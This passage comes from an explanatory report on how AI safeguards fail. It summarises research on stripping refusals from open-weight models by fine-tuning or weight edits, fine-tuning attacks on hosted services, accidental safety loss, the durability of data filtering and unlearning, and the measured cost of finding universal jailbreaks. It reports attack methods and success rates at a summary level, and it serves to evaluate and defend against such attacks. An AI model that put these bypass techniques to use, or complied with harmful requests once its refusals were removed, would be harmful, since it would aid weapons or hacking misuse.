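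They measured willingness and knowledge separately. For willingness, they put together 1,111 dangerous questions, 283 of them about biological weapons, and had another AI system judge whether each model complied. For knowledge, they used a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking that are harmless in themselves. They took the model's answer from the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D, so a refusal couldn't hide what the model knew. Then they multiplied the two:

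effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is this number after the removal of safeguards minus the number before.

The team removed refusals by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by editing the weights. The Llama models as Meta released them typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, although the 70-billion-weight model complied more often. With refusals removed, the models complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, ranging from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest both before and after.

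The released models already scored this well, which is the most direct evidence that safety training had left the knowledge intact. If accuracy had been low before removal and high afterwards, one could argue that fine-tuning had taught the model something or repaired some damage.

The gap grows with scale because the score depends on a model's knowledge multiplied by its compliance rate. Suppose that every model complied with 5% of dangerous requests before removal and 95% after. The smallest Llama's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest's from 0.04 to 0.81. Before removal, the low compliance rate keeps the score close to zero regardless of knowledge. After removal, the score roughly follows knowledge, which increases with model size. This calculation understates that increase, since blind guessing would get 25% on a four-option test. Knowledge beyond guessing doubles from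 the smallest model to the largest, from about 40% of the maximum to 80%.

Most of the models, from the smallest to the largest, would therefore have looked about equally safe to an assessor who tested only the released versions. The assessor would have underestimated dangerous abilities the most in the models that looked safest for their size.

The product of willingness and knowledge is a rough measure, as the team admits. The team measured willingness on dangerous questions and knowledge on harmless ones, so the product is too high if models do worse on the dangerous ones. A multiple-choice test is also weak evidence of whether a model could guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work. Both model families had fairly ordinary safety training, so the result may not apply to models built to resist tampering. The team couldn't fit the largest Llama into its standard tools, so it fine-tuned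 a compressed version and didn't try the weight edit on that model.

Removing safety training sometimes lowered the quality of a model's other answers. Another AI system rated fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 points worse, though the loss was smaller in larger models. Editing the weights had little effect on quality. These results put the four-factor formula's share of ability retained close to one for an open-weight model, at least on tests like these. OpenAI had a similar experience with gpt-oss in biology.

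However, removing refusals does not make a model more capable. Young cites a study in which a weight edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47% but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study, edited coding models agreed to plant vulnerabilities in software, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

A model's size may slow attackers down. A 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reports that safety training gets harder to remove as models grow, and that removing it can damage the largest ones. The article also reports a successful removal on Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, and cites a price of under $200 for an earlier model with 70 billion. Nobody outside the company knew how well the safety training in K2's successor, Kimi K3, would resist removal. At 2.8 trillion weights, K3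 is too big to run at home, but someone with enough hardware could remove its safety training and sell access to the model.

For some uses, a model may have few refusals to remove. The same article describes a joint British and American government evaluation of K3 as served by its developer, with all safeguards in place. The safeguards did nothing to stop K3 from attempting to develop software exploits. Similarly, gpt-oss had hardly any refusals to remove on hacking tasks.

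### Fine-tuning services on hosted models

A provider that sells fine-tuning trains a private version of its model on a customer's examples. It can inspect those examples, test the new model and filter its replies, so one might expect much better protection than with open weights.

In February 2025 the protection was poor. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), another FAR.AI project, tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro), as well as a 70-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. An automated judge scored each model on how specifically and convincingly it helped with harmful requests.

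| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Almost 100% | Very few |
| Harmfulness score | 6% at most | Over 80% for every model |
| Access needed | An ordinary account | A fine-tuning account, or the weights for R1 |

The training sets had at most 5,000 examples. Google did not block harmful training data at all, and the checks at OpenAI and Anthropic did not stop the attack. The team tried more than 30 versions of the attack. Even the request that models refused most often got an answer seven times.

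The scores need careful interpretation because the judge rated how convincing an answer was and had limited means of checking whether it was right. One version of R1 scored over 93%, higher than the version the team reported, but the researchers read its answers and found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality had dropped badly. They also read the reported version's answers and found them mostly detailed.

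Murphy's team concluded that anyone considering releasing a fine-tunable model should treat it as "the most dangerous possible version of that model", whether its weights are open or closed. For closed models this seems too strong as a general rule, partly because the team thought a simple filter on the models' replies would have stopped its attacks. Unlike an open-weight developer, a hosted provider can add such a filter after release, though the team complained that developers barely seemed to be trying. It also warned that nobody knows how to guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks.

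The three hosted models are several generations old, so the results don't give a success rate for the services of late 2026. Screening the training data is an incomplete defence. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which standard moderation filters, including OpenAI's, missed training examples that later weakened a model's refusals. These examples contain no harmful content, which is what the filters look for.

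Two groups have proposed scoring each training example by how far it would push the model towards unsafe behaviour, then removing the highest-scoring examples before training. Zhang and colleagues tried this on open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested a similar idea on three models. Both teams were trying to keep harmless datasets from accidentally making a model less safe. It is harder to stop someone who knows about the filter and designs training data to get past it, and neither paper is evidence that a commercial service could do so.

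A cautious deployer would therefore not rely on a hosted provider's training-data checks alone. It would also ask whether the provider screens what fine-tuned models write, and whether those filters are as strict as the ones on the standard model.

### Losing refusals by accident

A company can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it for an ordinary task. *Unforgotten Safety (2025)* reports that two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Mistral, became easier to attack after fine-tuning on school mathematics, on film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and on computer code. Harmful examples in the data made the problem worse, but it also appeared without them.

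Fine-tuning can greatly reduce a model's safety even when the training data is harmless. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions and answers, and its safety score fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0. The score is a model's rating of the responses, so it can't be converted into a rate of harmful answers. Early in training, the weights moved quickly in the same direction as they would under harmful training, but the score fell only from 5 to 4. Later, the movement slowed and the score collapsed. A company that checked the model halfway through might have concluded that it was still safe.

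Ability scores don't reliably show whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's safety training. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs (2026)* reports that Kimi-Audio, a model that takes spoken input, complied with harmful requests 53 percentage points more often after fine-tuning on harmless data, while its accuracy on a reasoning test fell by about 5 points. Accuracy rose slightly for another such model, Qwen2.5-Omni. A deployer who checked only the usual measures of quality could judge a fine-tuned model like these ready to release.

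Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3 8B's activations clearly separated harmful from harmless requests both before and after fine-tuning on harmless data, but that fine-tuning increased the model's general tendency to comply. This fits the newer research on refusal, which suggests that recognising harm and refusing it are separate. Fine-tuning data consists almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers, so a model trained on it also learns to answer. Open-ended questions with long answers weakened safety the most, but they are a natural choice for a company that wants a more helpful assistant.

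Experiments like these use data and settings that the researchers chose, so they don't show how often fine-tuned models in circulation have lost their refusals. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared 12 publicly shared variants of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with the official chat versions on 15 benchmarks covering safety, hacking, needless refusals and general ability.

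The eight Llama variants scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average. One of the eight was Meta's base model, which had never had the official chat training and scored 17.5 points lower. Without it, the average drop is about 3 points. The four Qwen variants were on average 0.7 points safer than the original. The paper describes the pattern as "not a uniform safety collapse", which is fair, but individual variants differed widely. A Qwen variant for coding lost 13.5 points on safety. Another, trained to call software functions, gained 18.5 points but did 30 points worse on the tests for needless refusals. General ability fell by about 9 points in both families, which many companies would notice before any change in safety.

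A variant's label was a poor guide to its safety score. One Llama variant had been edited to remove its refusals, yet it scored only 1.9 points below the official version on safety, a smaller drop than that of the variant for following coding instructions. The sample is small and leans towards models whose makers documented them well. Models of one or two billion weights may also behave differently from the larger ones a business would probably choose.

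The laboratory results show how bad an accidental loss of safety can be, but the audit suggests that severe losses are not typical. A company adapting a model can't tell from its data or the model's ability scores whether the loss is severe, so it has to repeat the safety tests on the finished model. If the model does poorly, it can be repaired. Han and Takahashi made a small add-on from the official chat model that raised the Llama variants' safety scores by 8.5 points on average, to slightly above the official version's, with little effect on needless refusals or general ability. This may be good enough for a company worried about its own customer-service bot, but they don't claim that the add-on withstands a determined attacker, and anyone who holds the weights can leave it off.

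### Altered models in real use

Young notes that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, hosts many models edited to remove refusals, and that anyone can get software that automates the editing. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, developers' safeguards on large open-weight models have sometimes lasted only days after release.

The article reports a test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. The organisation collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism, with one attempt per request and no jailbreaks. Two of the models had already had their safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Removing refusals made a big difference here, but the other models also complied with a fair share of requests. Across all 27 models, only 57% of responses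 were full refusals, and compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the person asking claimed to be a researcher.

Editing a model to remove its refusals may also change how it handles harmless tasks. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had two models and their edited versions predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over 18 weeks, making 21,600 decisions in total. None of the models ever refused, but the edited versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The edit also made Gemma slightly less confident and Qwen considerably more confident. Both edited versions came from the same publisher, whose methods may explain some of these changes. Still, a firm that uses an edited model to make decisions can't assume that it otherwise behaves like the original.

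Evidence that altered models have contributed to real attacks is much weaker. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. That count covers AI tools of every kind, so it doesn't show that attackers use altered models. Ordinary chatbots may be enough for much of what they want, given how often the unaltered models in the test complied.

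Sceptics have argued that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that many fears about AI rest more on worst-case reasoning than on demonstrated use. The article accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a model without refusals on a private computer is also cheap and simple, needs no account and leaves no logs with a provider. This is a reasonable argument that people might use such a model, but it isn't evidence that they have.

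The lack of logs also makes the record of known cases hard to interpret. If someone plans an attack with a hosted chatbot, the provider may have the conversation, and police can ask for it. To learn that someone used a downloaded model, investigators have to find the computer and think to search it. Known cases will therefore lean towards hosted models even if altered ones are in common use. Prosecutions also reflect what people were doing months or years earlier.

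## Can dangerous abilities be kept out of the weights?

Removing a model's refusals is dangerous only if the model knows something dangerous, so a developer could try to keep that knowledge out of the base model. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb, which would be of little use to a bomber even if it never refused a question about bombs. A deployer planning for the worst case would then need few extra precautions, because the model would be hardly more dangerous without its safety training than with it.

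The knowledge also has to stay out, but anyone who holds the weights can train the model on the missing material. Researchers therefore judge a safeguard's durability by how much further training, measured in steps, tokens or dollars, it takes to restore the lost ability.

### Filtering the training text

Most leading developers filter their pretraining text to some extent, but EleutherAI complains that none of them describes its methods. OpenAI's partial filtering for gpt-oss seems to have made little difference. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's article of the same name, tested a much more thorough filter and published the details. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from all the text and the others from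 filtered versions of it.

To build the filter, the team used another language model to list technical terms that appear in scientific papers on topics related to biological threats but rarely in ordinary writing. A simple text search then checked every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, checked the rest and removed those it rated too close to the dangerous topics. A stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The full process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

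The team tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The strong filter lowered average accuracy on the two versions from 39.7% to 29.9%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over chance. Average accuracy on general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%.

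In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic got a more modest result by removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities shrank by 33%, and it kept its useful abilities.

O'Brien's team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates), whereas safeguards added after pretraining had generally failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is useful for a company that adapts a model for its own work, because its fine-tuning may accidentally weaken the model's refusals but is unlikely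 to teach it virology.

However, these models were weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original questions, so filtering had little knowledge to remove.

Filtering works better against some harms than others. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of pretraining and found that the models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at removing knowledge than tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can learn to be abusive, or to go along with a harmful request, from almost any text. If they are right, filtering could help against biological weapons but would do very little about harassment or fraud, which need no rare knowledge. Hacking probably falls in between because so much of the skill is ordinary programming.

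### Information the user supplies

A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if that information is in the prompt. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Someone could get the same effect by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search engine.

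How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage with a search tool can also read it without the model. That argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model finds dozens of papers, reconciles them and explains them to a novice. The experiment can't settle how much a model would add to such a project, because the team designed the questions to be trivial for anyone with the abstract in front of them and so didn't test the many things a capable assistant can do with a paper beyond reading it.

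The team also tried circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It stopped the models from using the supplied abstracts, and it worked alongside filtering. But every combination of defences they tried failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that a hosted model relying on outside information in place of background knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which would give the provider's classifiers more to detect.

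### Filtering single words, and training in reverse

Filtering out whole documents is crude because a news story about farming may contain one paragraph about a disease, and the filter has to keep or discard the whole story. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, hiding the medical ones and leaving the rest of the document in place. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

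They measured the effect by estimating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the filtered model with token filtering, and about one thirtieth with document filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology, and they saw no loss in subjects further from medicine.

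Filtering also worked better as models grew. The paper warns that this trend could reverse, because a large enough model might learn a subject from the few examples that the filter misses.

In this experiment, token filtering made a model less knowledgeable about medicine but easier to train to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore use token filtering and safety training together.

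The figure of 7,000 describes how little medical knowledge the model has at release. Restoring that knowledge takes far less compute than the figure suggests, because an attacker can train the released model on concentrated medical text instead of repeating pretraining. To match the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens of this training as a model treated with RMU, a standard method of unlearning (removing knowledge from a finished model). The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

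In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make medical knowledge harder to restore by suppressing it throughout pretraining. They removed the most medical fifth of the text and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. A model with about a billion weights then needed training on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone and 0.23 million after token filtering.

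Recovery therefore took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression as after document filtering, and this advantage grew with model size, from three times in the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is still a small amount, as the paper acknowledges. It is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, or roughly the text of fifteen to twenty novels. Suppression had some lasting benefit over document filtering, since the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions at the end of the attack, but by then it had no advantage over the token-filtered model.

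These methods can't be reliably ranked by their token counts. Document filtering lasted for up to 305 million tokens in O'Brien's experiment and 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's, about three thousand times fewer. But the two experiments used models of different sizes, covered different subjects and measured different things: accuracy on biology questions in the first and prediction of medical text in the second. *TamperBench* (2026) identifies this as a problem across the field, because researchers choose their own attacks, assumptions and measures. It offers a common set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 open-weight models.

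A developer may also want to keep the knowledge available to some users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with small removable parts, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's part but only sometimes updated the shared weights. Removing a part left a model much like one that had never been trained on the subject. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

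The reduced models resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered ones, but the attack used only about half a million tokens, and the paper predicts that a better-equipped attacker would recover some of the ability. The protection also applies only to copies without the removable parts, so someone who stole the developer's complete weights would get the dangerous abilities too.

### Filtering in protein models

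Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and the preferred safeguard for biological models like these has been to filter viruses out of the training data.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of this kind, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, but had little effect on other proteins. Without filtering, larger models were much better than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations. Filtered models got 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins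 but only 36% on viral ones.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. Recovery cost more for larger models, so the authors think the cost might become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. Their estimate excludes the cost of finding the data because most of it is already public.

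When the researchers withheld only some families of viruses, the model generally stayed weak on those families despite its training on others. This favours the defender, because an attacker would need data on the withheld families, and restricting access to such data could work in fields where it isn't already on the internet. However, these tests measured predictions about proteins, and nobody has yet established how such predictions translate into biological risk.

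### Safeguards added after pretraining

Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run, so developers would prefer a safeguard they could add to a finished model. Unlearning is the most direct attempt at this. RMU, for example, trains the model so that its activations on dangerous text become close to random while its activations on other text stay the same. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the RMU model began with a larger deficit on medical text than the filtered models, but most of that deficit disappeared almost as soon as fine-tuning began. Similarly, in O'Brien's experiment, fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text with no special biology in it was enough to undo circuit breaking.

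Other methods leave the knowledge in the weights and try to make the refusals permanent. TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM, described as a "self-destructive" model, tries to arrange the weights so that any harmful fine-tuning also ruins the model's general ability. Both assume that the attacker will use fine-tuning.

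Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used two attacks that involve no training. One edits the weights to erase the model's refusal direction, and the other starts the model's answer with a few words of agreement. Success rates that the safeguards had held below 10% rose to between 16% and 97%. (The abstract gives the upper figure as 96%, which matches the highest rate for a protected model in the main results.) The weight edit accounted for most of the increase. Against a SEAM-protected Llama model with 8 billion weights, it raised the success rate from 2% to 73% on one set of harmful requests and from 0% to 96% on another.

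These rates use the best result from up to 96 slightly different edits for each request. Just ten edits chosen in advance still reached at least 70% against SEAM on all three test sets.

TAR did better, with the edit succeeding 26% of the time on the first set of requests and 62% on the second. Results on the third set are hard to interpret because the success rate was already 29% before any attack, and the paper gives both 33% and 77% for the rate after the same search over edits.

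TAR also lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test to 47.4%, from 68.0% for the unprotected model, so some of the apparent safety may come from the model being less capable in general. Here too, an automated judge rated how harmful the answers were, but not whether they were accurate.

One proposed remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates the weight edit during training and pushes the edited model away from harmful answers. On the 8-billion-weight Llama, ART alone lowered the edit's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time. Adding ART to TAR gave the best overall result: the edit succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%, compared with 83% and 50% for TAR alone. On a smaller Gemma model, ART cut the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests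 from 0% to 11%.

ART is a real improvement, but it still fails in about half of attempts, so it gives little reason to lower a risk rating. The paper predicts that robust safety will require removing the harmful knowledge itself, since all these methods leave it in the weights, where someone could reach it by another route.

### How high a recovery cost is high enough?

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but O'Brien and colleagues say themselves that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. The usual estimate of the computing needed for training is

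**operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens**

which gives about 1.3 × 10^19 operations for one of their attacks. Maiwald and colleagues put the price at about $50. If the number of tokens stayed the same, the formula implies about $7,000 for a model with a trillion weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise warns that resisting thousands of steps may cost an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars.

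Data could be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology questions and papers they used belong to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that gathering good attack data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. That estimate may be too high for some subjects, because the $200,000 also paid for writing test questions on several topics, which an attacker wouldn't need, and the papers came from a public medical database. It may be too low for knowledge that only specialists have, or that journals and governments withhold. An attacker also needs some skill in machine learning, although less than it takes to train a model from scratch.

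Deployers can justify a lower risk rating if recovering the dangerous ability would cost more than the attackers in question would pay, and more than getting the same help elsewhere. The thresholds below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured what attackers are willing to spend.

| Attacker | Recovery cost that would justify a lower rating | Does filtering reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model who can't fine-tune it | Not applicable, because the user can't retrain the model | Yes, if the model stays unhelpful when given documents and search |
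| Novice with downloaded weights | Hundreds or thousands of dollars, or skills the novice lacks | Perhaps, until someone shares a restored copy |
| Small skilled group | Tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars | Only if the data is scarce |
| Well-funded organisation | Millions of dollars | No |

A lower rating is easiest to justify for a hosted model without a fine-tuning service. A jailbreak can get past such a model's refusals but can't teach it a subject at the scale of these experiments. The developer can check this directly by testing a helpful-only version with a search tool. If that version shows little dangerous ability in the filtered subject, the developer will need to do little extra to plan for failed refusals there. Subjects the developer didn't filter would need their own assessment.

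Open weights are different because only one group has to pay to restore the missing knowledge. If a skilled group spent $50,000 and split the cost among a thousand users, each would pay $50. If the group gave the model away, the users would pay nothing. The developer should therefore compare the recovery cost with the budget of the most capable group likely to share or sell a restored copy, which could be far larger than a typical user's. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with millions of dollars for computing. The highest computing bill that Maiwald and colleagues measured was under $80, more than ten thousand times less.

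At these prices, the developer of an open-weight model should assess its risk as if someone had already restored the missing knowledge, unless the data needed to restore it is hard to get. Filtering may still delay attackers and keep the least skilled people from getting help in the first weeks after release. A developer who thinks filtering does more can test this by fine-tuning the filtered model on the best data an attacker could obtain. Few developers do so, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such an attack before release.

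## How much of the underlying model does a jailbreak recover?

Users can't retrain a hosted model that has no fine-tuning service, so they usually need a jailbreak to get past its refusals. In the four-factor formula, a jailbreak affects both the chance of getting past the safeguards and the share of ability the model keeps. The closer both are to one, the more realistic it is for the provider to plan for the helpful-only model.

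### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

The most direct comparison between providers is FAR.AI's July 2026 test of four leading hosted models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To count as a success, an answer had to be relevant and specific enough to act on, and it had to contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

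The team started with 67 jailbreak components, most of them publicly known, and wrote software that combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. One experienced tester chose the combinations for another 500. To keep costs down, the team tested an attack on the full set of requests only if it had already worked on at least half of two smaller samples.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
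|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Experience made a big difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but much more efficiently.

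The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on the random search against Grok, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower figure of $24 for hacking alone. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tries combinations one at a time, drops the weak ones early and tests the rest about a hundred times. By that measure, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain.

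These figures cover only the provider's charges, not the work of building the toolkit, the attacker's time, or the trouble of opening new accounts when the provider closes old ones. FAR.AI therefore treats them as a guide to relative difficulty. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions.

Biology was an exception to the generally weak protections. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models, which makes it hard to accept the announcement's claim that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain. The expert found ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert found about as many jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model with good protection against biological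 misuse is also hard to misuse for hacking.

Some hosted models take very little effort to jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that the testers used through DeepSeek's own service. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but three jailbreaks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain. These took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest was a public jailbreak made for the previous version of the model, and it worked without any changes. A deployer who knew only that the model refused direct requests would not have known how easily its safeguards failed.

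CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability. That puts it roughly level with the leading models of August 2025, when some developers were already adding safeguards against help with weapons. Overall ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, but a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro could plausibly give real help with biological weapons.

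The weaker models also affect the risk estimates for the stronger ones. Timm and colleagues point out that a terrorist refused by one model can try another. If a poorly protected model offers nearly the same help, a breach of a well-protected one adds less harm. The provider of the well-protected model can fairly lower its estimate of the harm its own model adds, although the public is no safer.

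### Why "none found" is not proof of safety

FAR.AI warns that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety". The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work, since a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one success. Someone choosing at random would then have to try and pay for hundreds of attacks, on average, to find one that works.

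But there are more than 100 million valid combinations, and 3 in 1,000 of those is over 300,000, so the result is compatible with that many working jailbreaks. A skilled attacker also wouldn't search for them at random. The failure of all 500 expert attacks is somewhat reassuring, but one person chose them all and had to spread them evenly over the main types of attack instead of concentrating on the most promising.

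A bigger gap is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies, because they take far more resources to run. Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. *aiXamine* (2026), another set of tests, shows how much the choice of attack can matter. On a scale where 100 is safest, Gemini 3 scored about 95 and 96 against two sets of direct attacks but only 20 against an adaptive one. GPT-5 scored about 99 and 97 against the direct attacks and 75 against the adaptive one.

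In the same tests, two Qwen3.5 models scored higher overall than every hosted model, including Claude 4.5, even though Qwen3.5's weights are open and its refusals may be easy to remove. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models, and these scores illustrate the problem.

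FAR.AI's definition of success is also strict. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain wouldn't count as universal, but it would be good enough for many attackers. In a sample that the team checked by hand, the automatic marking missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2% of the failures as successes. The sample contained no successful attacks on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the team couldn't measure how often the marking misses those. The test covered only chat, without tools or long tasks. Somebody had already got past Fable 5's safeguards once, in June 2026, after which Anthropic drafted a scale for rating how severe such jailbreaks are.

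More recent figures come from the security company Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt would get past each model's safeguards. By early December 2026, it included models released in November.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Low rates still add up over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, someone would have an even chance of at least one biological break after about 24 tries on Astra or 11 on Neon. The actual odds depend on how successes are spread across attacks. A rate of 2.9% could mean that every attack works about one time in 34, or that about one attack in 34 always works and the rest never do. A reliable attack would be much worse, because whoever found it could reuse it for each step of a project. Gray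 Swan's rates therefore can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, which are for attacks that work reliably.

Gray Swan also runs public contests to break models. In the November 2026 contest, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Success also varied among attackers. According to the tracker's contest figures, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants ever broke a model, though participants sent an average of over 1,200 messages each. An estimate that gives every attacker the same chance of success will be too high for most people and too low for the skilled minority.

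### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, measures the effort a jailbreak takes in experts' time. In its early tests, four models gave harmful answers 90% to 100% of the time when researchers repeated the same basic attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

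Some safeguards have improved a great deal since then. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the newer one, which took more than seven hours. Even so, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

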